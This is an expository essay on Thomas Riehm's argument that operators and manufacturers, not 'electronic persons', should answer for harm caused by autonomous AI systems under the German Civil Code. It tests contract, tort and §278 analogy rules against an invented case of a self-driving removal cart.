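# Thomas Riehm on liability for autonomous AI systems under German civil law

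## Riehm's thesis and the rules it relies on

If a machine running on artificial intelligence injures someone in Germany or destroys their property, who pays depends mainly on the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB). The drafters of the Code, in force since 1900, based liability on human wrongdoing. Autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs whose behaviour in a given case is not fully fixed or foreseeable by those who built or used them, fit that model badly. German private lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whether the Code is adequate for them. Some even want legislators to make the machines legal persons.

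Thomas Riehm wants people and firms to remain responsible for what autonomous AI systems do. Riehm holds the chair of German and European private law, civil procedure and legal theory at the University of Passau, works on contract and liability law with a focus on IT, and was writing about self-driving vehicles by 2014. Riehm makes the scholarly case in "Künstliche Intelligenz im Zivilrecht" ("Artificial intelligence in civil law"), written with Stanislaus Meier. It is the first piece in Fischer, Hoppen and Wimmers's *DGRI Jahrbuch 2018*, the yearbook of the German society for law and informatics, published in November 2019. In 2020 Riehm contributed to Kaulartz and Braegelmann's legal handbook, *Rechtshandbuch Artificial Intelligence und Machine Learning*, and made the case to general readers in "Roboter als Personen im Rechtssinne?" ("Robots as persons in the legal sense?"), a short article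 in the *Künstliche Intelligenz* issue of *Aviso*, the Bavarian science ministry's magazine.

Riehm argues that ordinary civil liability suffices for harm caused by AI. People and firms answer for the machine, so the law needs no new kind of person to do so. In the Aviso article, he grants that the BGB as it stands can leave a liability gap, a case in which an autonomous system causes harm and nobody has to pay for it, when nobody could foresee what a learning system would do. He proposes to prevent this gap by making the operator (the person or firm that uses the system for its own purposes) answer for what the system does, foreseeable or not. The operator enjoys the benefits of the system, so it seems fair that the operator should carry the risks. Riehm adds that some scholars would treat the manufacturer the same way.

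The article leaves open whether judges can reach that result under existing rules or the legislature has to write a new one. To support his thesis, Riehm cites the German government's Data Ethics Commission and the European Commission's expert group on AI. By his account, both recommended the "application or development" of suitable rules for attributing a machine's conduct to manufacturers and operators. Application would mean that ordinary law is already enough, while development would mean only that it is nearly enough, which is a weaker claim.

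### Contract, tort and strict liability

An injured person in Germany has two main routes to damages. The contract route is normally open only to someone who had a contract with the party they are suing. Under §280 BGB, a party who breaches a duty under the contract must compensate for the resulting harm, unless it was not responsible for the breach. Responsibility normally means intent or negligence, and negligence means failing to take the care the situation calls for. Under §278, a firm that performs a contract through employees is also liable for their fault. Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna, gives the example of a bank whose staff check a customer's creditworthiness (2020). The bank is liable for their mistakes even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Whether the same should hold when software does the checking is disputed.

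Tort liability requires no prior relationship between the parties. Under §823(1), whoever intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right owes that person damages. In practice, negligence often means breaching a duty of care, which requires anyone who creates or controls a danger to take reasonable precautions to protect others. Because §823(1) protects only these interests, a person who loses money without suffering injury or property damage usually gets nothing under it, while damages for breach of contract can cover such a loss.

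The burden of proof also differs, and it can decide a case. A customer who sues in contract has to prove the contract, the breach and the resulting loss. The other side then has to show that it was not at fault. A victim who sues under §823(1) has to prove everything, including fault. In lecture slides on automated driving, Klimke gives the example of an accident after which nobody can establish whether the car had warned the person inside and told them to take over. Under the general rules, the injured person bears the burden of proof and therefore loses on that point.

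On both routes, liability normally requires fault. Strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung), which covers harm from a source of danger regardless of fault, is the exception. The keeper of a car is liable for injuries that its operation causes, however carefully anyone drove, and the keeper of a pet is liable if it bites. The victim has to prove the harm and its cause, but nobody has to establish fault. In *Thöne, Meik, Autonome Systeme und deliktische Haftung*, a review of Meik Thöne's book on autonomous systems and tort, Armbrüster (2020) considers this a significant advantage for victims of road accidents. Armbrüster also agrees with Thöne that every new strict liability needs its own justification, and sees a constitutional reason for this, since making people pay without fault restricts their general freedom of action and sometimes their freedom to pursue an occupation.

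German law has no general strict liability for machines. A separate statute makes manufacturers liable for defective products even without fault, and an EU directive requires Germany to reform it by 9 December 2026. The reform treats software as a product however the customer gets it, according to A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law*. But liability under these rules requires a defect in the product and does not fall on the operator.

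### Why autonomy strains these rules

Riehm traces the difficulty to the link between a harmful result and a person's will. A conventional program follows if-then instructions that one person wrote and another can, with some effort, read. A learning system derives its behaviour from large amounts of data in a way that people cannot readily reconstruct. Yet liability for fault ultimately depends on something a person chose to do or carelessly failed to do. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator could foresee the system's behaviour, it may cause damage even though both did everything right.

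In one of the Aviso article's two examples, a robot lawnmower injures a neighbour's pet. Its owner had chosen and configured it with all due care, but the mower had "learned" from earlier runs that contact with small soft objects was harmless. The mower's owner may therefore not be at fault. A court could hold that using a learning mower is itself negligent, but that would amount to banning such devices, and Riehm does not want to lose what they can do. The manufacturer may also escape liability, because the mower had not yet learned the behaviour when it went on sale, and this would leave the pet's owner to bear the loss.

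The other example concerns contracts. An online retailer lets an algorithm set prices within a fixed range. The algorithm leaves the range and grants discounts so large that the retailer loses money. Some lawyers argue that the retailer should not be bound by these offers, since they did not correspond to its will. Buyers who relied on the offers would then lose their bargain, and perhaps also a good offer elsewhere that they had turned down. §823(1) would not help them much, because they have suffered no injury or damage to property.

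Both cases are hypothetical, and Riehm says only that the mower's owner "might" not be at fault and the manufacturer "might" not be to blame. Whether they were negligent depends largely on how precisely they must have been able to foresee the harm. Lawyers with quite different aims describe the same difficulty in establishing fault. Klimke notes the argument that drivers are not liable for a malfunction they could neither detect nor override, because they are not at fault themselves and there is no basis for attributing the system's error to them. Forster and Rieder (2021), who favour legal status for robots, also find it hard in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* to establish fault in users who cannot influence or control the robot.

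### The electronic person

One proposed answer is the electronic person, a legal status that would let an AI system itself hold rights and owe debts. Riehm explains its appeal by comparison with human helpers. If someone uses a human helper for a task and is not personally at fault, the victim may have no claim against that person but does have one against the helper. If the helper signs a contract in the principal's name without authority, the helper may have to perform it. When a machine replaces the helper, there is no second debtor, and the electronic person would provide one.

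In February 2017 the European Parliament took up the idea in a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to examine several options, including, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of electronic persons. Riehm writes that Parliament "suggested" this construction, which is more accurate than Forster and Rieder's report that it called on the Commission to grant autonomous robots the status.

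Riehm rejects legal personhood for AI systems for practical reasons. It is unclear what would count as the person, because networked swarms and pure software agents, unlike single robots or cars, are not tangible things. Siri or Alexa, for example, could be one person for the central service or a separate person for every installation. Someone would also have to decide how much capacity for learning a system needs to qualify. A public register, like the one for companies, could solve some of these problems. But giving every intelligent algorithm its own assets would tie up a "downright grotesque" amount of capital, with no assurance that it would cover the damage. With compulsory insurance, somebody would still have to pay the premiums, and insuring the operator would achieve the same thing. Personhood might also fail to influence the system's behaviour. People obey liability rules partly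 because they dislike losing money or liberty, but an AI system may not be programmed to protect its assets, and then the threat of losing them would not make it adapt its behaviour to the law.

These objections show that an electronic person would be clumsy, but not that it would be unnecessary, since a victim with hospital bills is better off with a clumsy debtor than with none. The rejection therefore also depends on the liability thesis. If the operator already owes the money, the electronic person adds only a debtor whose assets have to come from the operator or the manufacturer anyway. If nobody owes it, the proposal has a point, but a legislature could instead close the gap by making operators strictly liable. So the case against the electronic person needs only the weaker version of the thesis, that liability of people and firms can be made to cover the harm. The claim that legislators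 can leave the BGB alone needs the stronger version, that existing law already covers it.

Forster and Rieder draw the opposite conclusion from the gaps they see. They would add electronic persons to the BGB as a third category, beside natural and legal persons, with only the rights and duties needed for dealings with robots. Compensation could come from compulsory insurance or from a fund that the producer and operator pay into. They admit that such a fund would not reliably protect victims against insolvency, and that some AI systems have no definite location. Their financing plan also tends to support Riehm, since the producer and operator still end up paying, though indirectly.

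Most other commentators agree with Riehm on this point. Wendehorst also rejects the electronic person. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), Auer replies to Gunther Teubner, who wants to give software agents partial legal capacity to avert an ever-growing responsibility gap. Auer considers this neither necessary nor suitable. Armbrüster adds that users and manufacturers could use the electronic person to avoid liability, and would then have less reason to be careful. English common law offers a precedent of sorts. It once allowed an object that had caused harm to be sold for the victim's benefit, but replaced this practice in the nineteenth century with strict liability combined with insurance.

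In October 2020 the European Parliament recommended a draft regulation on civil liability for AI, which the editorial *Regulierte Intelligenz* (2021) describes as the first outline of harmonised operator liability. The scholarly debate has continued nonetheless. Hawighorst's Tübingen dissertation, *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), examines possible grounds for granting AI systems legal personality. It treats the responsibility gap separately for contract formation, contractual liability and non-contractual liability.

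### An invented case: the removal firm's cart

An invented case illustrates what each rule does. A removal firm uses a self-driving cart, bought from a manufacturer, to carry heavy items from its lorry to the customer's door. The cart's software adjusts its steering based on earlier jobs. The firm's staff load a customer's piano and enter the correct destination. Halfway there, the cart swerves across the pavement, knocks down a passer-by and tips over. The passer-by's injuries cost 20,000 euros in treatment and lost earnings, and the piano, worth 8,000 euros, is destroyed. Nobody gave the cart a wrong command, and nobody can explain why it swerved. It is unclear whether the firm or the manufacturer should have taken further precautions.

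The firm is the operator. The customer can sue it under their contract, and the firm then has to show that it was not at fault. The customer can also sue in tort, because the piano was the customer's property. The passer-by has no contract with anyone involved, so they would have to prove under §823(1) that the firm or the manufacturer was negligent, even though neither can explain why the cart swerved. If the cart were an electronic person, it would owe the customer and the passer-by 28,000 euros, and its only money would be what the firm, the manufacturer or an insurer had put aside for it.

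## Tort liability for one's own fault under §823

The passer-by knocked down by the removal firm's cart has no contract with anyone, so the claim rests mainly on §823(1). Under German tort law, people bear their own losses unless a statute shifts them to someone else. A German justice ministers' working group on autonomous systems therefore treats liability as an exception that needs a reason (Justiz NRW, 2019).

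Courts examine such a claim in steps. The claimant must have suffered an injury to one of the interests that §823(1) protects. The defendant must have caused that injury, either by an act or by failing to do something they had a duty to do. The injury must be unlawful, which it normally is unless the defendant has a justification such as self-defence. The defendant must have acted intentionally or negligently. Finally, the injury must have led to damage.

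A claim for pure financial loss generally fails at the first step. The passer-by's lost earnings are covered because they result from a bodily injury, but a café owner who loses a day's trade because the overturned cart blocks the street would normally get nothing. §823(2) adds a claim against anyone who breaches a statute meant to protect others, such as product safety law, but the Justiz NRW report describes the importance of that route for products as "at least theoretical".

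### From the swerve back to a human decision

Only human behavior counts as conduct under §823. Legally, the cart's swerve is an event, like a tile sliding off a roof, however much it resembles a decision. The cart has no duty of care, so it cannot be negligent. A court therefore looks for earlier points where a person could have acted differently, such as buying the cart, installing or skipping an update, or sending the cart out that morning.

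Factual causation alone is rarely hard to establish here. Mayrhofer (2025) points out in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* that merely switching a system on can be enough. It is much harder to establish that the person breached a duty of care and that the harm would not have happened if they had complied.

Negligence requires that the harm was foreseeable and avoidable with proper care. The standard is objective, so a removal firm must show the care people can expect of removal firms, even if it is inexperienced. Horner and Kaulartz, whose 2016 article the working group relies on, also doubt that it is fair to blame users for what they could neither foresee nor control, and their doubt grows the more independently a system acts.

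But German courts normally require a defendant to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not the precise course of events. Anyone who sends a heavy self-driving cart along a pavement can foresee that it might hit someone. On that reading, foreseeability is easy to establish, and the dispute is then about whether the firm could have avoided the accident. Requiring the firm to leave the cart in the depot would amount to the ban that Riehm wants to avoid, so the useful question is what the firm should have done while still using it.

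### What the operator has to do

In Riehm's mower example, the owner had chosen and configured the machine with care. The Justiz NRW report, again following Horner and Kaulartz, gives a fuller list of the duties an operator may have in selecting, operating and monitoring the system.

Selection means checking that the system suits the job. A cart built for warehouses may be the wrong choice for a pavement full of schoolchildren, so a firm that moves it from one to the other should check again. Operation includes entering the right destination and respecting the weight limit. This duty shrinks as the machine takes over more of the work, because there is less for a person to get wrong, and monitoring then matters more. The operator must check whether the system still meets current safety standards, whether it needs a software update and whether it has started behaving oddly. If it has, the operator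 must step in. Careful selection counts for less over time if the cart adjusts its steering after every job.

For all of these duties, the Federal Court of Justice requires only precautions that are possible and reasonable. According to Mayrhofer, a precaution is possible if the assured knowledge of the relevant experts offers a solution ready for practical use. Whether it is reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including the size of the risk and the cost of the precaution. Most of the rulings concern manufacturers, but Mayrhofer sees no reason to limit the test to them.

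Economists have a formula for this trade-off, named after the American judge Learned Hand. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of that harm. Suppose a yearly inspection of the cart costs 300 euros and would reliably prevent an accident like the one with the piano, which caused 28,000 euros of damage. If such an accident has a 0.5% chance of happening in a year, the expected loss is 140 euros and the firm may skip the inspection. At 2%, the expected loss is 560 euros and skipping it is negligent. The formula's usefulness is controversial and German courts do not cite it, but Mayrhofer thinks they tend to reason this way implicitly. The formula also explains why earlier malfunctions matter so much to a case, since they raise P and the operator knows that they do.

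The standard of care also rises with the importance of the interests at risk, with life and health ranking above property. Wilmer's lecture slides, *KI-Haftungsfragen*, cite the Federal Court for the rule that a court considers the threat to other people, the importance of the endangered interests, and the effort that one can reasonably expect. Mayrhofer would also demand more of a wealthy market leader than of a start-up, but only by setting standards for groups of firms, because an individual firm's shortcomings do not lower the standard.

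Wilmer asks whether it is enough that a system makes fewer mistakes than people do, and whether a user who follows the technical standards can ever be careless. A low error rate is a good argument for using the system at all, but a poor defence to a particular accident, because machines and people do not make the same mistakes. Hacker, in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, distinguishes errors that only AI systems make, errors that only humans make, and errors that both make. An autonomous cart might have fewer collisions than a porter with a trolley but swerve at nothing, which a porter would not do. A firm that knows this has to deal with it. According to the Justiz NRW report, neither the approval of a car nor the conformity assessment of a medical device relieves those responsible of civil liability.

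### When people and AI decide together

The cart acts alone, but often a person stands between an AI system's output and the harm, such as a doctor who can accept or reject a suggested diagnosis. Mayrhofer's article is about the firm that organises such decisions. Under German law the firm is liable in tort only for its own fault, so its liability depends on what it should have arranged. It must select, instruct and supervise its people and its AI systems, and coordinate the two.

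The experiments that Mayrhofer collects suggest that firms need more than a human check. Jussupow and colleagues had physicians make diagnoses from radiological data. The physicians were right about 77% of the time without AI advice, about 90% with correct advice, and about 55% with wrong advice. Liel and Zalmanson chose a task that hardly anyone gets wrong, picking out which of three items was as long as a fourth. People without advice were right about 98% of the time. Those given wrong advice under an AI label followed it in about 27% of the tasks, against 19% when the same kind of advice supposedly came from humans. People can also trust a model too little. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes preferred a human adviser, even after seeing the model do better than the human.

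Mayrhofer uses this research to identify precautions that a court could regard as possible. Staff can write down their own assessment before they see the AI's. The firm can add a second AI system, train staff to question both the AI and their own judgment, and tell them how well each performs. A firm may not disguise AI advice as human advice where the law requires it to disclose the source, even if the disguise might work. How much of the rest is reasonable depends on the stakes. A machine translation of instructions for a medicine should be checked more carefully than one of a Christmas card to a business partner.

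This is more concrete than anything in the Code, and it gives a claimant a specific omission to allege against the firm. Mayrhofer acknowledges several of its limits. Results vary with the task (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no over-reliance on AI in school board decisions about hiring teachers), and experience with a reliable system can make people less watchful. Judges may also struggle to use research from other fields. Causation is a further problem, because most of these precautions make errors rarer without eliminating them. Even if a second system would have reduced the share of people who follow bad advice, the claimant must still show that it would have prevented this particular doctor's mistake.

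### The manufacturer's duties

The manufacturer can also be liable under §823(1), and German courts have divided its duty of care into four parts. The manufacturer must design the product safely, produce each unit according to the design, and give users adequate instructions and warnings that account for their lack of technical knowledge. After the sale, it must monitor how the product performs and act if a danger emerges.

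Because every copy of a piece of software is the same, production errors matter less than design and later monitoring. A claimant might argue that the cart's designers should have set a fixed limit on what it could learn, so that no sequence of earlier jobs could teach it to turn sharply near a pedestrian. If customers then reported strange steering, the manufacturer would have to investigate and perhaps issue a warning or an update.

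Claimants used to find it very hard to prove what had gone wrong inside a factory. The Federal Court of Justice eased this burden in 1968, in a case about a poultry farm whose hens died of fowl pest because the vaccine they were given against it contained active virus. Since then, if a victim proves that a product was defective when it left the manufacturer and that the defect caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that it was not at fault. This shift in the burden of proof is one reason to heed the Justiz NRW report's warning not to overrate the practical difference between fault-based liability and the separate no-fault liability for defective products.

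The reversal helps only someone who can prove the defect. A contaminated vaccine is defective from the start, but the cart may have been safe on delivery and learned its unsafe behaviour on the firm's own jobs. In that case, the passer-by has to argue that the capacity to learn such behaviour was itself a design defect. That argument is plausible, but the passer-by has to prove it, probably with an expert's help.

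### Presumed fault: helpers, children, animals and buildings

For some sources of danger, the Code presumes that the defendant was careless. Under §831, someone who uses a helper for a task is liable for harm that the helper unlawfully causes in carrying it out. The principal avoids liability by showing that they selected and supervised the helper carefully, or that the harm would have happened anyway. This is liability for the principal's own presumed fault, and the helper need not have been at fault. Similar rules apply to people who supervise children (§832), keepers of working animals and those who look after animals for others (§§833 and 834), and people responsible for buildings that collapse or shed parts (§§836 to 838).

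The working group offers two reasons for these presumptions. The defendant is closer to the evidence, and it seems right that people answer for special risks, such as those of running a business under §831. Both reasons fit the cart rather well. The removal firm has the cart's records, which the passer-by has never seen, and it uses the cart to make money.

Scholars including Wilmer and Hacker have discussed applying §831 to machines by analogy, extending it beyond its wording because the law has an unintended gap and the interests are alike. The Justiz NRW report gives no general answer on presuming fault and favours looking for gaps product by product first. Mayrhofer, whose book *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* compares liability for human, animal and technical agents, leaves the question open in the 2025 article. Mayrhofer adds that even if courts accepted the analogy,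 the firm would not be liable without fault, because §831 does not impose such liability for human helpers either. A firm with good records of how it chose, maintained and monitored its cart would rebut the presumption of fault. The analogy would therefore help victims only when nobody can find out whether the firm was careful.

### The passer-by's claim in two versions

Suppose first that the cart had swerved twice in the previous week. Staff told the manager, who sent it out again because the firm had a full day of bookings. The passer-by has a bodily injury. The relevant conduct is the manager's decision to keep using the cart without an inspection, for which the firm is responsible. Had the manager withdrawn the cart, the accident would not have happened. The firm has no justification. It was negligent because it knew of this exact danger and could have avoided it by accepting a few late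 deliveries. It owes the 20,000 euros for treatment and lost earnings, and probably compensation for pain as well. Nobody has to explain why the cart swerved, because the firm's knowledge that it did is enough.

The passer-by still has to find out about the two earlier incidents. If the staff stay silent and the firm keeps the logs, a strong claim may look hopeless. German courts can expect a defendant to give details about matters that only it can know. This helps the passer-by but does not shift the burden of proof. Mayrhofer describes the victim's ignorance as extending to the AI system, how people work with it, and the organisation around both. An explainable system would address only part of that ignorance.

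The European Commission's 2022 draft AI Liability Directive would have given victims some relief by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if a defendant failed to comply. One recital suggested that the draft would not apply where a person had caused the harm after taking an AI system's advice, since the damage could be traced to a human act. Mayrhofer objects that the victim's difficulty is proving that the act was careless, not identifying it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement.

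Now suppose that the firm did everything right. It chose a cart made for pavements, trained its staff, installed every update and checked the logs each week, and the logs showed nothing unusual. If the cart still swerves, the injury, the causal link and the damage are the same as before, but the claim against the firm fails because the firm was not negligent. Even if §831 presumed its fault, the firm could rebut the presumption with its records. Suppose that the manufacturer also met the state of the art, tested the cart thoroughly and had received no complaints. Then §823 gives the passer-by no claim against anyone, and this is the liability gap. A health insurer or employer may cover part of the loss, but they have nobody to recover it from either.

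Tort law has always left some victims to bear their own losses. A careful porter who faints and drops a wardrobe on someone, for example, owes nothing. But a porter who simply turned and ran a loaded trolley into a pedestrian would almost certainly be negligent and personally liable. If the autonomous cart makes the same movement, nobody is liable. Victims are therefore worse off when a firm replaces a careless person with an autonomous system that fails in the same way. Fault-based liability cannot correct this by itself, however strictly courts define the duties of care.

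### Orders to stop

German courts have begun to hold firms responsible for what their automated systems publish, although the best-known rulings are not about accidents. In 2024 the Regional Court of Kiel reportedly ordered a business-information service to stop publishing a false notice that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The service's software had generated the notice automatically from register data. In 2025 the Regional Court of Hamburg reportedly issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

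In both cases the main remedy was an order to stop, not compensation for an injury. German law does not require fault for such an order, so a firm may have to take down a false statement by its software even if it could not have foreseen the statement. To obtain damages under §823(1), however, the companies and groups concerned would have to prove negligence, just as the passer-by does.

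## Contract liability and the analogy to §278

The removal firm's customer is better placed than the passer-by, because the customer has a contract. The breach and the loss are easy to prove, since the firm promised to deliver the piano undamaged and the piano was smashed on the pavement. Under §280(1), the firm, as the debtor (the party who owes performance), must then show that it was not at fault.

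A firm without good records will usually fail to do so. A firm that has them can succeed, as under §831, and then it owes the customer nothing.

Special rules in the Commercial Code would make a real removal firm liable for most damage in transit even without fault, up to a fixed limit. The general rules matter more for businesses not covered by such special rules, such as cleaning firms, and the piano can stand in for their customers' property.

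### Answering for an assistant

Under §278, a debtor is liable for the fault of a performance assistant (Erfüllungsgehilfe), a person the debtor uses to perform the contract, even if the debtor organised the work carefully. If a firm's porter carelessly drops a customer's piano, the firm must pay for it, however well it chose, trained and supervised the porter.

The porter has no contract with the customer and so cannot breach one. Courts therefore imagine that the debtor had done what the assistant did and ask whether the debtor would have been at fault, an odd test that matters for machines. Lohmann and Preßler, in *Die Rechtsfigur des Erfüllungsgehilfen im digitalen Zeitalter* (2021), a comparison of German and Swiss law, consider this test outdated. They borrow an example from another scholar, Tröger: one can easily picture a blacksmith doing his journeyman's work, but not a town that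 runs a hospital performing a heart transplant. They would instead ask whether the work met the standard of care that the debtor had promised, and define an assistant's "fault" as conduct that falls short of this standard.

The law has so far treated tools differently. In Hacker's example, a cleaner's vacuum cleaner that has always worked explodes and destroys a vase. On the prevailing view, the cleaning firm is liable only if it chose, used or maintained the appliance carelessly. Otherwise the customer has to seek compensation from the manufacturer.

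### Why a machine needs an analogy

§278 applies to "persons" whom the debtor uses. The Code does not define the word, and Lohmann and Preßler find that its drafters were thinking more of the debtor's promise than of who the helper was. But everyone who counts as an assistant under the rule, whether a human being, a company or a partnership, can hold rights and owe duties, which a machine cannot do. Lohmann and Preßler reject direct application because calling a machine a person under §278 would upset the system of the whole Code.

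Lohmann and Preßler think that both conditions for an analogy, an unintended gap and similar interests, are met. The legislature enacted §278 so that debtors who use helpers could not avoid liability by organising their business well. If a firm that uses machines only has to select, instruct and monitor them properly, its duty to perform shrinks to a duty to organise, as the Code provides in tort. The interests are similar because, whether the helper is a person or a machine, the customer neither knows nor chooses it and cannot control it, while the debtor can anticipate what might go wrong.

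Some scholars object that a court applying §278 by analogy would indirectly give machines legal capacity. Lohmann and Preßler reply that an analogy treats two cases alike in one respect and does not change the machine's status. This is convincing, because the purpose of §278 is to keep the original debtor liable. The assistant needs no assets or rights of its own for that, since §278 gives the customer no claim against it.

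### The bank's software and Riehm's position

In *Ist der Roboter haftbar?* (Forschung & Lehre, 2020), Wendehorst gives the example of a bank that uses software for credit checks that employees used to do. The bank is liable for its employees' mistakes. Wendehorst reports that, on what was probably the prevailing view, it is not liable for the software's errors if it bought the software from a recognised company, followed the instructions and monitored its use. A customer with the same contract and the same loss therefore loses the claim because of the bank's decision to use software, in which the customer had no part. Wendehorst doubts that this is legally or ethically acceptable and thinks the better arguments favour the analogy to §278 for highly autonomous machines.

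In contract, an analogy to §278 would come close to the operator liability that Riehm wants, but he does not want to reach this result by changing the machine's status. Lohmann and Preßler cite his 2020 article in the journal *Recht Digital* as critical of partial legal capacity, the limited status that Teubner proposes. That status would let a machine count as an assistant without any analogy. This criticism does not commit Riehm to the analogy, however, since a new statutory rule could also make operators liable.

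Riehm's reason, that whoever benefits from a system should carry its risks, is also a common argument for the analogy. Hacker finds it too vague on its own. If firms compete, customers also benefit from the machines through lower prices. Hacker gives more weight to the fact that the firm can usually control the risk better than the customer, for instance by having the system audited or by changing what it is rewarded for in training. A removal firm that bought a finished cart can hardly retrain it, but it can test the cart, restrict its routes or replace it, which the customer cannot do.

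### Whether there is any fault to attribute

Many scholars reject the analogy because §278 attributes fault and a machine cannot be at fault. Hacker reasons that an AI system cannot be blamed because it carries out whatever action its trained mathematical function rates as best, without getting distracted or passing over a better option it has recognised. Konertz and Schönhof (2020), in *Das technische Phänomen „Künstliche Intelligenz“ im allgemeinen Zivilrecht*, agree that an AI system can never be at fault, because it has no will.

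Hacker first replies that human free will is controversial too, and that well-known criminal lawyers regard the ability to act otherwise as an unproven legal assumption. A court is unlikely to decide a contract claim on that basis. His second, more practical reply is that the fault requirement in §278 serves to limit how much the debtor has to answer for, not to punish anyone, since the debtor may have done nothing wrong. A different test can set that limit for machines. Many scholars also think that even a human assistant need not be capable of fault, but the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf took the opposite view in a decision published in 1995, so the question is unsettled.

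A court could also drop the requirement of fault and make the debtor pay for whatever the machine does wrong. Some scholars want this, but it would amount to a guarantee, and Hacker thinks only the legislature may introduce one. If it did, Hacker would rather impose it on manufacturers, who have the most influence over the risk while they develop and train the system.

The debtor's own duties, together with presumed fault, are often enough where safety is concerned, but perhaps not elsewhere. Wendehorst points out that nobody may use a dangerous machine with unpredictable behaviour near children's feet, so the user of a robot mower that injures a child will usually be liable anyway. The same reasoning does not apply to the bank, which is surely allowed to use software for credit checks. Hacker adds that own duties leave the same gaps as §831, and that a claim against the manufacturer is a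 poor substitute. Customers would then have a debtor they did not choose, who may be harder to sue or more likely to go bankrupt.

Konertz and Schönhof also object on grounds of causation. German law does not hold people liable for wholly improbable consequences of their conduct, and they argue that this excludes liability for an AI system's unforeseeable behaviour. Rules that attribute the behaviour to someone else would then solve the problem of fault but not that of causation, and only liability without fault could close the gap. The objection has some force if the relevant conduct is the decision to use the cart. But under the analogy the cart's own movement counts as the firm's performance, and damage to a piano is not at all an improbable consequence of the cart swerving while carrying it.

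### How autonomous the machine has to be

Hacker would not extend §278 to every machine. A vacuum cleaner carries a product risk, which the manufacturer mainly bears, while an employee who makes independent decisions carries a personnel risk, which §278 places on the employer. An autonomous system carries both risks, and Hacker uses its degree of autonomy to decide which one prevails.

Hacker would treat a system as an assistant if it is fully autonomous, meaning that it works without human supervision and adapts its behaviour in ways that nobody has programmed in detail. The cleaning robots common in 2018 worked unsupervised but did not qualify, because they followed fixed rules. Hacker rejects the analogy for systems that need constant guidance. In those cases the debtor answers for the person who should have been watching. For systems in between, the classification depends on how often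 people have to step in. If they do so only at isolated points, the machine is an assistant. If it is still on trial and a human companion has to correct it in many critical situations, it remains a tool.

The removal firm's cart steers itself and adjusts its behaviour based on earlier jobs, so it probably qualifies. But even a fully autonomous machine can fail because of an ordinary product defect, and Hacker would not apply §278 to a robot that explodes because of bad soldering. This distinction is a problem for the customer, because nobody can explain why the cart swerved. If a wheel bearing broke, the firm is liable only for its own carelessness. If the software chose a bad path, the firm is liable for the cart's conduct. The outcome may then depend on who has to prove which happened.

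Lohmann and Preßler use a different criterion, the delegation risk that arises because the debtor hands over part of the performance. They do not think it matters how intellectually demanding the task is, since human assistants range from unskilled labourers to specialists. A court applying this criterion would not have to examine how the machine learns, but it would still have to decide whether a firm had delegated a task to the machine or merely used it.

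### A careful human or a good machine

If the analogy applies, the court needs a standard for judging the machine's conduct. Hacker would ask whether the same conduct would have been careless in a human. In Hacker's example, a cleaning firm's robot is working in a customer's flat, where a vase worth 500 euros stands on a table whose base looks like a tree. The robot's neural network misclassifies the table as a tree further away, and the robot knocks the table over. Nobody could have foreseen this particular error, but a human cleaner who knocked over a clearly visible table would normally be careless, so the firm has to pay.

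In a second flat, thin foil imitates a plastered stone wall so well that a careful person would mistake it for stone. The robot brushes against the foil and tears it, though the same contact would not have harmed stone. The firm owes nothing. The two cases also show that this liability is not a guarantee, because the debtor does not have to pay for everything the machine breaks. But as in tort, a low error rate is no defence, since the customer with the broken vase still has a loss.

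Hacker acknowledges a drawback of the human standard, which is that a firm gains no legal advantage from using a robot that could recognise the foil, even though such a robot would prevent damage. The alternative is to compare the machine with other machines, and to hold the debtor liable only if this whole class of system fell short of the technical standards in force when it went on sale or was last updated. Hacker sees the appeal of this, but in 2018 found no sufficiently precise standards for machine learning. Such standards are also addressed mainly to manufacturers, while the customer's contract is with the firm using the machine. That problem will remain even if the standards become more precise. A purely technical standard could also leave the owner of the vase without compensation if all the good robots on the market mistake such tables for trees.

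Lohmann and Preßler also begin with the human standard. If a care home resident falls because a care robot left her alone for a moment, the home is liable only if proper care required constant supervision. They expect the comparison to fail once machines do a job in a completely different way from people, or do jobs that people never did, and courts would then need a digital standard. The bank may already be close to that point if its software turns down a reliable customer because of a pattern in thousands of data points. No clerk would have looked for the pattern, so it is hard to say how a careful clerk would have judged it. Wendehorst doubts more generally that rules made for human knowledge and experience always suit machines, and suggests that new rules based on objectively defined spheres of risk may be better in the long run.

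### The piano with and without the analogy

If the firm knew of two earlier swerves and sent the cart out anyway, it was itself careless, so it owes the customer 8,000 euros under §280(1) without relying on §278.

If the firm did everything right and can prove it, then without the analogy it rebuts the presumption of fault and owes nothing. With the analogy, that proof does not help, because the court looks at how the cart behaved. A careful porter would not have veered across the pavement with a piano for no reason, so the firm owes the 8,000 euros, provided that the swerve counts as the cart's own decision. Hacker notes that the presumption in §280(1) also covers an assistant's fault, so the firm would have to show that a careful porter would have done the same. It might succeed if the cart's camera had recorded a child running into its path.

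The analogy to §278 doesn't help the passer-by, because §278 applies only where the parties already have a legal relationship, such as a contract, and the passer-by had none with the firm. A careful firm could therefore have to pay for the piano but not for the passer-by's treatment, even though the same swerve caused both losses.

### Whether an analogy counts as existing law

German courts may fill unintended gaps in a statute without the legislature's permission in each case. In that sense an analogy is part of existing law, and someone who relies on it can still say that the BGB is adequate. Lohmann and Preßler conclude that the rules on assistants are ready for AI systems, but recommend adding a sentence to §278 that would extend it to debtors who perform by means of a "technical application", a term broad enough to include simple machines. Hacker also presents the solution as feasible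 under current law, but describes the substitute for fault as a development of that law.

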